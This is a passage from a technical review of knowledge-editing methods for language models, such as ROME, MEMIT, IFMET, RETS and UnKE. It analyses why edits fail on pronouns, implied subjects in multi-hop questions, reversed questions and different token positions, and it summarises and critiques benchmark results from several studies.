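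In ordinary writing, a typo, a capital letter or a case ending turns a name into a new string, and the tokenizer always gives that string its own standard tokenization. No published study seems to have measured how often edits survive such changes. The evaluation scheme in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) includes aliases and unrelated facts, but the standard tests don't score changes in spelling, capitals or inflection separately.

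The closest evidence on inflected names is a remark in *Breaking Boundaries* (2024), a study of editing across languages, that ROME and MEMIT have problems in languages with many different word endings. The study also attributes unstable results in Hindi, Tamil and Kannada to scarce training data, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble comes from the endings.

Testing this for ROME would take fairly little computation, because match scores can be calculated on the unedited model. A researcher could write each of CounterFact's subjects in lower case, in capitals, with a hyphen and with one typo, and compare the keys. Testing the edits would need a control, because the unedited model may not recognise "Spaec Needle" either. The informative cases are those in which both the unedited and the edited model give the old answer to the misspelled name.

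If the scores turned out low, an editor could write the fact once for each common spelling, as for aliases. Capitals and hyphens would add only a few edits per name. Finnish has about fifteen grammatical cases, so covering one place name in Finnish could take about fifteen edits. Typos are too varied to list in advance.

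## Pronouns, descriptions and subjects that are never named

Every question so far has contained the subject's name in some form, even if misspelled or translated. People also ask about things without naming them at that point, or at all. Suppose an edit moves the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford, an example from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*. The edit adds its vector only at tokens whose key resembles the one stored for "Spain", and the following texts differ in where such a key could form:

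| Text | Where the name stands | Where a matching key could form |
|---|---|---|
| "Spain lies in south-western Europe. Its capital is" | Earlier in the text | At "Spain" |
| "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is" | Nowhere | Possibly at another token, in a higher layer |
| "Madrid is the capital of" | In the answer | Nowhere, until the model outputs "Spain" |

### Pronouns: the name stands earlier in the text

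In the first text, the key at "Spain" can't depend on the sentence after it, so its match score should be close to 1 and the edited layer should add nearly the full vector there. Attention in later layers then has to carry the result further than usual. The end of the prompt could read it directly from "Spain", or the layers above the edit could first copy it to "Its". Attention below the edited layer could also make the vector at "Its" resemble the one at "Spain", giving the pronoun its own matching key, but that seems unlikely in GPT-J, where ROME edits layer 5 and few layers come before it. A phrase such as "the country" that refers back to a name in the text should behave the same way.

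This account is an inference from how the edits work. No published study seems to have measured match scores at pronouns or traced which token the model reads the edit from. However, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested the behaviour directly in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*. They edited one CounterFact record at a time in Llama 2 7B Chat, then asked a question that used either the subject's name or a pronoun. Before the question, they put the subject's Wikipedia profile with the old answer removed. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer appeared in the generated text.

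| Editor | Name, no profile | Name, after the profile | Pronoun, after the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.9% | 55.7% | 21.3% |
| MEMIT | 99.9% | 81.2% | 39.6% |
| SERAC | 100.0% | 70.9% | 5.3% |
| IKE | 99.7% | 93.2% | 83.5% |

The last two columns are the fair comparison because they differ only in the name. With the pronoun, ROME lost about three fifths of its remaining successes and MEMIT lost about half. The losses were similar in Llama 2 13B, where ROME fell from 53.9% to 19.5%, and on zsRE questions, where it fell from 20.9% to 8.7%.

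The model can usually find a fact through the pronoun, so trouble working out what the pronoun refers to is unlikely to explain ROME's drop. IKE, which puts the new fact into the prompt, lost only about 10 points. Ma and colleagues also tested KN, an editor that succeeded on only 2.3% of the edited prompts and therefore left the model close to unedited. That model gave the old answer to 50.8% of the questions with the name and 43.3% of those with the pronoun. ROME's edit carried over to the pronoun much less well than this original knowledge, since the KN-edited model kept about 85% of its old answers and the ROME-edited model kept only 38% of its new ones.

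When another language model rewrote the question as a fill-in-the-blank sentence, scores after the same profile were nearly as low as with the pronoun, at 24.7% for ROME and 43.9% for MEMIT. The edit may simply be weak whenever the model has other information about the subject to draw on. Adding a random second profile in front changed the two editors' scores with the name or the pronoun by at most 4 points, and ROME's score on the fill-in-the-blank sentences rose to 43.4%. For these two editors, the content of the text therefore seems to matter more than its length, which fits the earlier finding that 512 tokens of unrelated text lowered ROME's score by only about 10 points.

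A simple remedy is to replace the pronoun with the name before the question reaches the edited model. Ma and colleagues suggest this for ROME and MEMIT and report that it improves results on average. The replacement requires a system that resolves pronouns correctly, but many language models can do that.

### Conversations and longer texts

In a conversation, the subject's name is often several turns back. Ma and colleagues made 50 successful MEMIT edits to Llama 2 7B Chat and had GPT-4 play a user who deliberately approached each edited fact through related topics. In 38% of the conversations, the model first gave the new answer and later went back to the old one. In another 22%, it withdrew the new answer and settled on neither. The related topics could also have caused these failures, so we can't tell how many were due to pronouns.

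Chat formatting may matter too. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) tested MEMIT and its own editor, CoRE, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both succeeded much less often when the preceding text was in the user's turn instead of directly before the sentence to complete. In the user's turn, the tokens that mark a change of speaker separate the name in that text from the answer.

Models also use pronouns in their own writing. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) asked edited models to write one article about the subject and another about a related entity, such as the Champ de Mars for the Eiffel Tower. A trained classifier then rated the articles from 1 to 7. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the rating for how well the subject's article agreed with the edit rose from 2.2 without an edit to 5.4 with ROME or MEMIT, so the edit usually reached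 the article in some form. The rating for agreement with the subject's other facts fell from 3.5 to about 2.

Some of the lowest-rated articles contradicted themselves. In one, a sentence naming Nintendo as the iPod's creator was followed by one naming Apple. In others, the subject's name changed from "Delon" to "Deloy" to "Deloyg", or the article drifted from the subject to another entity. An edit whose effect fades could produce such contradictions, with the new fact appearing near the name and the old one further on. But Rosati and colleagues didn't rate sentences with pronouns separately, and the people whose ratings they used to check the classifier agreed only weakly (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.35, where 1 is full agreement).

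### Subjects that the model has to work out

The second text in the opening table never mentions Spain. To answer it in steps, the model has to work out that Barcelona is in Spain and then recall Spain's capital. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Spain is its implied subject. RippleEdits includes such questions. After an edit to Prince's sibling, for example, the model has to name the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, and that founder is Prince. *MQuAKE* (2023), the benchmark behind most of the results below, builds questions from chains of two to four facts in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next.

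The position of the edited fact in the chain makes a large difference. In "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is", the edited fact comes first, so the subject's name is in the text. In the Barcelona question it comes second, and the name is missing. Zhang and colleagues drew about 300 two-hop questions of each kind from MQuAKE and edited GPT-J with PMET, the MEMIT variant:

| Test | Edited fact first (subject named) | Edited fact second (subject implied) |
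|---|---|---|
| Old answer before editing, question | 50.6% | 41.7% |
| New answer after editing, question | 64.3% | 2.9% |
| Old answer before editing, sentence to complete | 20.3% | 18.6% |
| New answer after editing, sentence to complete | 43.4% | 4.6% |

The unedited model answered both kinds about equally well, so implied subjects aren't much harder in themselves. The edit just doesn't reach them.

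To find out why, Zhang and colleagues took two-hop sentences that the unedited GPT-J completes correctly. At the last token of each prompt, they read the vector at each layer as if it were the final output, as Geva and colleagues had done. The implied subject ("Spain") was most prominent in layers 15 to 17, and the answer ("Madrid") in layers 21 to 24. When the prompt named the subject, the subject did not peak before the answer.

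They then tested whether the model uses this information. One layer at a time, they changed the last token's vector just enough to push "Spain" to the bottom of the ranking while keeping the answer's score at that layer the same. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 lowered the answer's final probability, while suppressing an irrelevant word had no effect. In prompts that named the subject, the same intervention had almost no effect beyond the input layer.

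A similar intervention on the MLP outputs lowered the answer's score in layers 17 to 21, and the pattern also appeared in LLaMA-2-7B. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model looks up facts about an implied subject in deeper MLP layers, at the last token of the prompt. The evidence for the MLPs is weaker than the evidence for the vector as a whole, because they measured the effect in the same MLP output they had altered. Words such as "Spain" and "Madrid" probably have similar output directions, so suppressing one could lower the other's score directly, and testing an irrelevant word as a control wouldn't rule this out.

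If they are right, the edit fails because PMET, like MEMIT, edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, and the model assembles the information about Spain only after those layers have run. In the edited layers, no token of the Barcelona question has a key much like the one stored for "Spain", so the match scores are small everywhere and the edited model computes almost the same thing as the original. The vector at "Barcelona" may well contain something about Spain in early layers, but the scores of 2.9% and 4.6% suggest that its key is not similar enough to the stored one.

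The model may answer some questions without using an implied subject. If the training text often mentioned Barcelona and Madrid together, the model could have learned a direct link between them. Zhang and colleagues mention such shortcuts but assume that the model reasons step by step. Editing the facts about Spain, in any layer, would not change an answer that came from a shortcut.

### Writing the fact into deeper layers as well

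IFMET, the method of Zhang and colleagues, writes each fact twice. The first stage is an ordinary PMET edit with the prompt "The capital city of Spain is", made at the last subject token in layers 3 to 8. The second stage uses a two-hop prompt such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is" and writes to layers 16 to 20. It takes its key from the last token of that prompt, where the implied subject, Spain, should be represented by those layers. Zhang and colleagues take the linking fact (Barcelona is in Spain) from Wikidata and keep only links that the model itself gets right.

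They tested the method with one ingredient removed or changed at a time, using part of MQuAKE and GPT-J:

| Editor | Multi-hop questions | The edited prompt itself | Neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | 15.9% | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| IFMET | 28.4% | 99.6% | 69.9% |
| Second stage only | 23.1% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Second stage in layers 3–8 | 15.1% | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Second stage with the single-hop prompt | 17.7% | 100.0% | 77.7% |
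| Second stage not at the last prompt token | 18.1% | 88.2% | 78.6% |

The gain disappears almost entirely if the second stage uses shallow layers, another token or the single-hop prompt. The first two results support the explanation above. The third is weaker evidence, because the model usually completes the single-hop prompt correctly after the first stage, so the search for a target value may have had little left to change. IFMET also lowers specificity by about 9 points. Its second key comes from a token that follows the relation, so other questions about capitals may partly match it.

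On LLaMA-2-7B, IFMET raised multi-hop accuracy from 16.4% to 28.4%. Zhang and colleagues built the two-hop prompts from relations and facts in MQuAKE, so some prompts may closely resemble the test questions, which would inflate the score. When LLaMA-2 generated the prompts itself, accuracy still reached 26.9%, which suggests that any such effect is small.

A simpler remedy is to repeat a normal ROME edit in several layers. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* calls this Redundant Editing. The researchers ran ROME separately at each chosen layer of GPT-J, always with the key from the last subject token, then loaded all the edited layers into one model. Editing six layers between layers 5 and 20 raised accuracy on two-hop questions from 16.1% to 31.6%, averaged over edits to the first and second hops.

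The next table shows this alongside IFMET, with the results split by the position of the edited fact. The two pairs of rows are based on different questions (IFMET's have up to four hops and sometimes several edits) and different prompts for measuring specificity, so only comparisons within a method family are reliable.

| Editor | Edited fact first (subject named) | Edited fact last (subject implied) | Neighbours unchanged |
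|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | 12.1% | 6.5% | 78.6% |
| IFMET | 20.2% | 33.4% | 69.9% |
| ROME, layer 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| ROME, layer 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| ROME, layers 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

The single-layer results fit the idea that the model needs facts in a certain order. A first fact written at layer 20 comes too late for the model to use in a second lookup, and a second fact written at layer 5 comes too early, so editing one layer can't work for both kinds of question.

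The 39.8% needs more caution. When the edited fact comes last, the right answer to the whole question is the edit's new object, so a model that gave this object in reply to almost any similar question would do well without working out the implied subject. The model with six edited layers comes close to doing that, since it kept its answers for neighbouring subjects in only 17.0% of cases. Questions where the edited fact comes first are a useful check, because their right answer is something else. On these, Redundant Editing lowered accuracy from 28.3% to 23.3%. IFMET passes the same check, raising accuracy from 12.1% to 20.2%.

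The researchers themselves report that after an edit to the first fact, the model often stops at the new object and doesn't go on to the second fact. They estimate that this blocked 29.8% of otherwise correct answers with one edit at layer 5 and 55.8% with edits at six layers, compared with 3.2% before editing. The 55.8% estimate is based on 23 correct answers, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 23.3% on 240 questions, so the exact value is doubtful. The model's generated text also became much more repetitive, with a measure of its variety falling from 621 to 290.

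### Choosing the layers by their neurons

IFMET and Redundant Editing use layers fixed in advance. *ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) chooses them by examining individual neurons. A neuron here is a single component of an MLP's key together with the output vector it multiplies. Value neurons directly raise the probability of the answer, while query neurons raise it indirectly by activating value neurons in later layers.

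Yang and colleagues switched off the 100 strongest query neurons in GPT-J's layer 16 and then in layer 18, which reduced performance on two-hop questions by 46.2% and 61.9% respectively. The number of active value neurons fell from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18, and from 33 to 7 in layer 19. They take this to mean that an implied subject works through query neurons. Their editing method, ACE, therefore uses PMET to edit the most important query and value layers.

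They evaluated it on MQuAKE questions that the unedited model nearly always answers correctly:

| Editor | GPT-J | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, old answer | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| ROME | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| MEMIT | 38.6% | 18.7% |
| PMET | 37.0% | 20.8% |
| ACE | 46.5% | 58.2% |

The paper's headline gains of 9.44 and 37.46 points are over PMET, but the gains over the best competitor in each model are 7.9 and 29.5 points. In GPT-J, ACE did worse than MEMIT on questions with a single edited fact (45.3% against 64.3%) and did better only when a chain contained several. The older methods may also have performed worse than usual. ROME succeeded on only 64.2% of its own edited prompts in GPT-J, whereas Meng and colleagues measured 99.9% on CounterFact.

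It is also unclear which layers ACE edits. The analysis places GPT-J's query layers at 16 to 18 and its value layers at 28 to 30, although GPT-J has only 28 layers. The appendix on settings instead lists layers 3 to 8 and 26 to 28. The Qwen results are more promising, since fixed layers chosen for older models do badly on those models, but the evidence about neurons doesn't explain the results as well as the paper suggests.

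Yang and colleagues didn't test IFMET, and IFMET's scores come from a set with many questions that the model could never answer. Dividing each editor's accuracy by the unedited model's accuracy on the old answers roughly corrects for this. On GPT-J with step-by-step prompts, ROME then gets 42% in the IFMET paper and 36% in the ACE paper, and PMET gets 40% and 38%, so the two tests seem similar in difficulty. By the same measure, IFMET gets 72% and ACE gets 47%. This suggests that IFMET works better on GPT-J, but only a direct comparison could confirm it.

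### Letting the model write the name first

If the model writes out its intermediate steps, the missing name should appear in the text. After "Barcelona is located in Spain. The capital of Spain is", an ordinary edit has a matching key and needs no deeper layers. Prompts that ask for these steps helped, but less than expected. In GPT-J, PMET's accuracy for edited facts that come last rose from 6.5% to 11.9%, and the model still gave the old answer in 43.2% of cases. Accuracy also rose from 12.1% to 19.8% when the edited fact came first, where the name was already in the question. Much of the gain may therefore come from something other than naming the subject.

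Zhang and colleagues don't report how often GPT-J wrote the right name, and a small model without instruction tuning may often have failed to. It would help to know whether the old answer persisted even in texts that contained the name. If so, the cause would be the distance or the surrounding text, as with pronouns, rather than a missing key.

*K-Edit* (2025) also hints that written steps help ordinary edits. Without them, GPT-J edited with K-Edit answered 14.5% of MQuAKE's multi-hop questions, nearly twice ROME's score. With them, it scored slightly lower than ROME.

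### Reversed questions

In the third text from the opening table, "Madrid is the capital of", the subject is the answer. None of the text's tokens should have a key like the one stored for "Spain", so the match scores are near zero and the edited model should still continue with "Spain". But once the model has written "Spain", the edit can take effect. If the next sentence begins "Its capital is", the model may well continue with "Hartford" and contradict the previous sentence.

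Meng and colleagues acknowledged that the two directions of the Space Needle fact need separate edits. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing* cites an early investigation by Thibodeau (2022), which found that ROME's edits often fail to carry over to the reverse direction. This happens because ROME writes the edit at the last subject token, and neither choosing a better layer nor writing more copies at that token would fix it.

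According to the survey *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, a good edit should also change the reversed fact. This is easy for symmetric relations. An edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince needs a second edit that makes Prince a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe, with its key taken from the last token of "Carminowe".

Other relations are harder to reverse. After an edit moves Spain's capital away from Madrid, "Madrid is the capital of" has no right answer, and ROME can't delete the old fact because it always needs a new object to write. A reversed relation may also have many right answers. CounterFact moves Gazi University to Glasgow, but when asked about universities in Glasgow, the model should still name the ones that are really there. An edit stored at "Glasgow" that made "Gazi University" almost certain would prevent that.

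Word order can cause the same problem even when the question isn't reversed. In a sentence that begins "In the centre of Paris stands the Space Needle", a model must predict the city before it reaches the name. An edit about the Space Needle can't influence that prediction unless the name appeared earlier in the text. Standard tests rarely reveal this, because their prompts put the subject before the answer.

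## Writing the edit at other tokens

Several of the failures described so far follow from the choice of token, such as the collision between facts about one subject and the missing key when a question never names the subject. ROME did worse at other tokens in the sweep by Meng and colleagues, but later researchers have tried them with modified methods, as IFMET does at the end of a two-hop prompt. In a model that reads left to right, the options differ in what the key can depend on:

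| Token | What its key can depend on | Expected gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last subject token | The name and any words before it | Survives rewording after the name | Facts about one subject share a key |
| Last relation token | The name, the relation and their wording | Separate keys for separate facts | Rewording changes the key |
| Last token of the question | The whole question | Nobody has to mark a subject | Rewording changes the key |
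| Object token | The whole statement, including the answer | Can reach reversed questions | Exists only if the text contains the object |

### The last token of the question

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Everything is Editable*, wanted to edit free text, where it can be hard to say what the subject is. A question about Charles Strachey's contributions to British politics and law, for example, calls for a paragraph, not for one object. They first checked how much ROME and MEMIT depend on a marked subject. On KEBench, a set of factual questions with rewordings, they ran both methods twice, once with the key from the last subject token and once with the key from the last token of the question:

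| Editor and token | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, last subject token | 77.90% | 68.40% |
| ROME, last token of the question | 44.10% | 23.60% |
| MEMIT, last subject token | 74.80% | 64.30% |
| MEMIT, last token of the question | 37.60% | 27.10% |

The match score predicts the loss on reworded questions, because the key at the end of a question depends on how the question is phrased. The loss on the original question is harder to explain, since ROME makes the layer return the target value for the stored key whichever token that key comes from. One possible explanation is that the stored key is an average over several prefixes, and the key at a question mark may vary more with the prefix than the key at the end of a name does.

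The choice of layer could also matter. ROME and MEMIT normally edit early or middle layers, which suit the last subject token, whereas IFMET edits much deeper layers when it writes to the end of a prompt. The test shows that ROME and MEMIT need the subject to be marked in their current form, but other kinds of edit might still work at the end of a question.

UnKE (Unstructured Knowledge Editing), the method that Deng and colleagues propose, is one of these. It uses the word "key" differently. UnKE's key is the last token's vector in the residual stream after layer 7, so it includes whatever attention and the MLPs have gathered from the question by then. The edit has two steps:

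1. With the weights frozen, gradient descent searches for a change to this vector that makes the model produce the target answer.
2. Further training changes the weights of layer 7, both attention and MLP, until the layer itself produces the changed vector for this question.

The training in the second step minimises the sum of three squared errors. The first pulls the last token's vector towards its target. The other two penalise changes to the vectors of the question's earlier tokens and of every token in a random sample of ordinary text. Without the second term, the semantic similarity between the model's answer and the target answer fell from 99.6 to 21.2 out of 100. This makes sense because the first step finds a vector that works when the earlier tokens are unchanged, and later layers use those tokens too.

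Deng and colleagues tested UnKE on UnKEBench, a collection of 1,000 texts containing false claims. For each text, ChatGPT wrote a question, a rewording of it, and several short questions about details. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B Chat. Overlap is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the target text's word sequence appears in the answer. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices.

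| Method | Overlap, original question | Overlap, reworded question | Score on detail questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 45.1 | 39.1 | 24.4 |
| MEMIT | 41.0 | 38.8 | 26.4 |
| LoRA | 85.1 | 85.3 | 34.5 |
| UnKE | 98.7 | 77.7 | 42.5 |
| IKE, without worked examples | 39.4 | 35.8 | 94.6 |

A model edited with UnKE reproduces the target text almost word for word when asked the original question. Rewording the question lowers the overlap with the target text by 21 points for UnKE but does not lower it for LoRA. When UnKE wrote 64 texts into the model at once, the overlap for reworded questions dropped further, to 60.5, while the overlap for the original questions stayed above 99.

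The detail questions are a harder test because they end in different tokens and ask for different things, so the trained layer may not produce the changed vector for them. UnKE scores 42.5, the best among the methods that change weights, but the model still gets most of the details wrong in a text it can recite.

UnKE also beat ROME on KEBench, scoring 94.3% on original questions and 86.4% on reworded ones, even though ROME was given the marked subject. UnKE preserved unrelated facts about the object less well than ROME on KEBench (68.8% against 76.8%), but it preserved unrelated facts much better on a set of recent Wikidata facts (79.1% against 54.8%).

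These results don't isolate the effect of the token, because UnKE also retrains an entire layer, whereas ROME makes a rank-one change to one matrix. When Deng and colleagues trained only that layer's MLP, similarity on the original question was still 95.4, so attention isn't the main source of the gain. The results lack a test of UnKE's training procedure at the last subject token, which would separate the effect of the token from that of the training.

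A single vector may also be too little for a long answer, so AnyEdit (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the new text into chunks and writes an edit for each one in turn. The keys for the later edits come from tokens inside the answer itself. These edits therefore probably depend on the model having written the earlier chunks correctly, since a different opening would produce different keys.

### The last token of the relation

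An edit at the last subject token can change facts other than the intended one. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe using ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that Lionel Messi is a native speaker of Chinese. The edited model also names Shanghai Shenhua as his club. They attribute this to the key, which can't depend on the relation "is a native speaker of".

Their own method, RETS, moves the edit to the last token of the relation, which in their prompts is also the last token of the prompt. They chose this token by causal tracing, with the noise on the relation instead of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, restoring one output at the last relation token recovered 2.23 percentage points on average, compared with at most 0.06 at any other position. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model makes its prediction at that token, so restoring a late vector there nearly restores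 the prediction itself.

In their second, more informative analysis, they read each layer's vector as a ranking of vocabulary words, as Geva and colleagues did. After "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of", the top words at layer 35 included "English", "Arabic", "Sanskrit" and "Italian". The vector at "of" seems to collect possible answers to the relation. This levels off at about layer 36 of 48, which is where RETS edits GPT-2 XL.

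A key of this kind says a lot about the relation and perhaps too little about the subject. RETS therefore changes ROME's formula. It collects keys at the same token from 20,000 prompts about various subjects, puts them in the columns of a matrix Kᵣ, and requires the edited layer to treat them as before. The match score becomes

m(k) = k∗ᵀ(C + KᵣKᵣᵀ)⁻¹k / k∗ᵀ(C + KᵣKᵣᵀ)⁻¹k∗

The added term is large in the directions that these prompts share, such as those for a common relation. Its inverse gives those directions less weight, so the score depends more on what distinguishes the edited subject.

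Liu and colleagues added a test to CounterFact that they call relation specificity. It counts how often the right answer to an unrelated question about the edited subject stays more probable than the new object. The unedited model scores 100% by construction. Subject specificity is their name for CounterFact's neighbourhood score. All the results in the table are for single edits to GPT-2 XL:

| Records | Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Subject specificity | Relation specificity |
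|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | MEMIT | 94.9 | 79.5 | 77.4 | 61.3 |
| 1,000 | RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.7 | 79.3 |
| 10,000 | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| 10,000 | RETS without Kᵣ | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |

ROME's score of 41.1 means that the new object became more probable than the right answer in 59% of these unrelated questions. RETS does far better on this test but scores 25 points lower on paraphrases. RETS differs less from MEMIT, scoring 18 points higher on relation specificity, 8 lower on paraphrases and 9 lower on other subjects. Their averages across the four scores are almost the same, at 78.3 for MEMIT and 79.9 for RETS.

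Liu and colleagues explain the exchange by measuring keys at the last relation token. Keys for prompts with the same relation but different subjects had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, while keys for paraphrases, which should share the edit, averaged only 0.39. Keys at the relation token therefore seem to group prompts more by their wording than by the fact they express. At the last subject token, *Beyond the Covariance Trap* found the opposite pattern, although in a different model, with very similar keys for different phrasings of one fact and almost perpendicular keys for different subjects. Cosine similarity isn't the match score, but the key of an edit stored at the relation token would, on average, be closer to the keys of other subjects than to those of its own paraphrases. This fits the results without Kᵣ, where subject specificity drops to 35.1.

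The extra term also lowered a measure of variety in the edited model's generated text, from 626 to 577, and from 618 to 542 in GPT-J. The 20,000 prompts come from CounterFact, which has only 21,919 records and also supplies the test questions, so RETS may have seen many of the facts it was later scored on preserving. On zsRE, with the same CounterFact prompts, RETS had an efficacy of 83.5% and a paraphrase score of 77.9%, compared with 99.8% and 87.8% for ROME.

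RETS edits one fact at a time, and Liu and colleagues leave batches of edits to later work. Moving the key should help with several facts about John Smith, because each relation would have its own key. But keys for facts that share a relation could then collide. For example, an update that gives many countries a new head of government would take its keys from nearly identical wording. With a similarity of 0.54, those keys would be harder to separate than keys at the last subject token.

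### Subject, verb or object

Some statements have no named subject. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) adapts MEMIT to judgments about whether a statement such as "people eat stones" is plausible. The adapted method can write the edit at the subject, the verb or the object, and no single choice is best for every kind of statement.

Left-to-right attention suggests why. The key at "people" is the same in every statement that begins with that word, so an edit there would also affect "people eat soup". An edit at "eat" would affect the smaller set of statements that begin with "people eat". Only the key at "stones" can depend on all three words, so an edit there would be the most specific to this judgment. But if the mistake concerns everything people eat, that edit would be too narrow, and one at "eat" would be better. Word order also matters, because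 in "stones are food for people" the key at "stones" can't depend on "people". Edits to ordinary facts can avoid this choice because a proper name usually identifies the subject by itself.

### Models that read in both directions

If left-to-right attention is the reason for choosing the last subject token, the choice should matter less in a masked diffusion model, where every token can attend to the entire text. Park and Jo found that edits in such models still worked best at the last subject token and also worked well at the first. Guo and colleagues ran a second test with a different editor.

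They first examined what information the subject's tokens gather in LLaDA-8B. Attention in the first layer matters most, and they restricted which tokens the subject's tokens could attend to there. When the subject's tokens could attend only to the relation's words, 84% of that layer's causal effect remained, compared with 21% when they could attend only to each other. In this model, the relation's wording therefore enters the subject's key even when the relation comes after the name.

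Guo and colleagues then wrote edits with a version of ROME at the first subject token, at the last, and with a setting that takes the mean over all of the subject's tokens. They used BAKE, a benchmark that also asks about each edit in reverse. To avoid choosing and testing on the same data, they compared the positions on 4,694 edits and then repeated the comparison on 1,000 others:

| Position | Edited prompt | Paraphrase | Reverse question | Reverse yes/no question |
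|---|---|---|---|---|
| First subject token | 97.5% | 67.6% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| Mean over the subject | 97.9% | 75.4% | 58.6% | 55.9% |
| Last subject token | 98.2% | 82.1% | 61.0% | 57.8% |

All three positions give usable edits, which supports the idea that left-to-right attention makes the early tokens of a name poor addresses in ordinary models. But the last token still leads by 14.5 points on paraphrases, and it also led on the larger set. Guo and colleagues suggest that later positions in the name gather more of the surrounding context, although they didn't test this. The gap for long names may be larger than the table shows, because the three settings are identical for single-token names.

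The sweep covers only the subject's tokens, but the full method also writes a second key at the object, so that the model can answer reversed questions, which give the object and ask for the subject. It takes this key at the new object while the subject is hidden. In LLaDA, editing at the subject alone left accuracy on reversed questions at 22.5%, against 22.4% for the unedited model. Adding the key at the object raised it to 42.0%, and fitting both keys to several partly hidden versions of the statement raised it to 63.2%. In Dream-7B, the scores for the same steps were 20.1%, 73.0% and 83.6%. Reversed questions therefore need their own key, even in a model that reads in both directions.

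They also measured the match score, using the highest value at any token of the question. For reverse questions, it rose from 0.08 with the subject's key alone to 0.56 with the object's key as well. For paraphrases, it stayed at 0.61 to 0.62 under all three versions of the editor, yet the edit's effect on the answer more than doubled in the full version. The effect evidently depends on more than the fraction of the vector that arrives. At the same fraction, a target value fitted to several versions of a statement has a larger effect.

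On CounterFact, a version that didn't hide parts of the relation scored 53.7% on paraphrases in LLaDA and 72.1% in Dream, far below ROME's usual scores in left-to-right models. The models differ in many ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a relation that enters the key would lower the scores like this. The full method, which does hide them, raised the scores to 67.9% in LLaDA and 99.2% in Dream. In effect, these models face a problem like that of RETS even though the edit stays at the same token.

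### Putting the new fact in the prompt

All of these methods store an address in the weights. No address is needed when the prompt contains the new fact, because attention can read the fact from the text at any token where it is needed. Cohen and colleagues tested this as a baseline in RippleEdits, putting "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question. It scored higher overall on the benchmark than the methods that change weights.

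On the detail questions in UnKEBench, IKE, which gives the model the text in the prompt, scored 94.6, more than twice UnKE's 42.5. IKE's answers overlapped little with the target text, probably because a model that understands a text can answer in its own words. Deng and colleagues call the comparison unfair, since the model only has to find an answer in a passage it has just read. This objection matters more if the aim is to change what the model itself knows than if the aim is a right answer.

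However, a fact in the prompt can also affect answers to unrelated questions. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, IKE did well on aliases but changed most of the answers about neighbouring subjects.

### Thousands of edits in a row

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study models that need new facts continually. They derive an update that, when edits arrive one at a time, gives the same weights as writing all of them at once. They list subject-centred editing as an open problem, arguing that an edit anchored to a subject copes badly with several relations or contexts for that subject, especially in long texts, where edits can interfere with or overwrite each other. They call for editors that take the relation and the context into account. But their own editors still take the key from the last subject token, which they describe as the most effective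 choice in practice.

Their results help to separate damage that accumulates over many edits from a problem present from the start. With the new update on Qwen3-8B, success on CounterFact's edited prompts fell only from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000. Success on paraphrases was already just 54.4% after 1,000 edits and fell to 49.0% after 10,000. An edit counts as successful only if the new object is the model's top prediction, which is stricter than CounterFact's usual criterion. Still, most of the paraphrase failures can't be due to the last 9,000 edits, and a better way of combining many edits leaves this weakness largely unchanged.

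They also compared their version of AlphaEdit with IKE after 10,000 edits:

| Model | IKE, edited prompt | IKE, paraphrase | AlphaEdit, edited prompt | AlphaEdit, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0% | 51.2% | 92.5% | 71.4% |
| GPT-J | 75.3% | 32.5% | 95.6% | 61.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 61.0% | 23.1% | 90.2% | 59.4% |

The two methods differed by less than a point on unrelated prompts. On Llama 3, IKE used 46 GB of memory and took 1.28 seconds per edit, compared with 36 GB and 0.32 seconds for AlphaEdit. Here the weight edits did better on paraphrases in all three models, the reverse of what results on UnKEBench and RippleEdits suggest.

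The suggestion that GPT-J and GPT-2 XL are bad at learning from a prompt can't fully explain IKE's poor results on them, since Yao and colleagues measured almost 100% for IKE on GPT-J, for both original and reworded zsRE questions. The two evaluations differ in dataset, scoring and number of facts.

The number of facts may well matter, because a prompt can't hold 10,000 of them and some other system has to pick the relevant ones for each question. If that system compares the question with the stored facts, it can miss the right fact when the question uses an unfamiliar alias, just as an edit can fail when the alias doesn't match the key stored in the weights. This is probably also why SERAC, whose classifier has to match questions to stored edits, did so badly on aliases.
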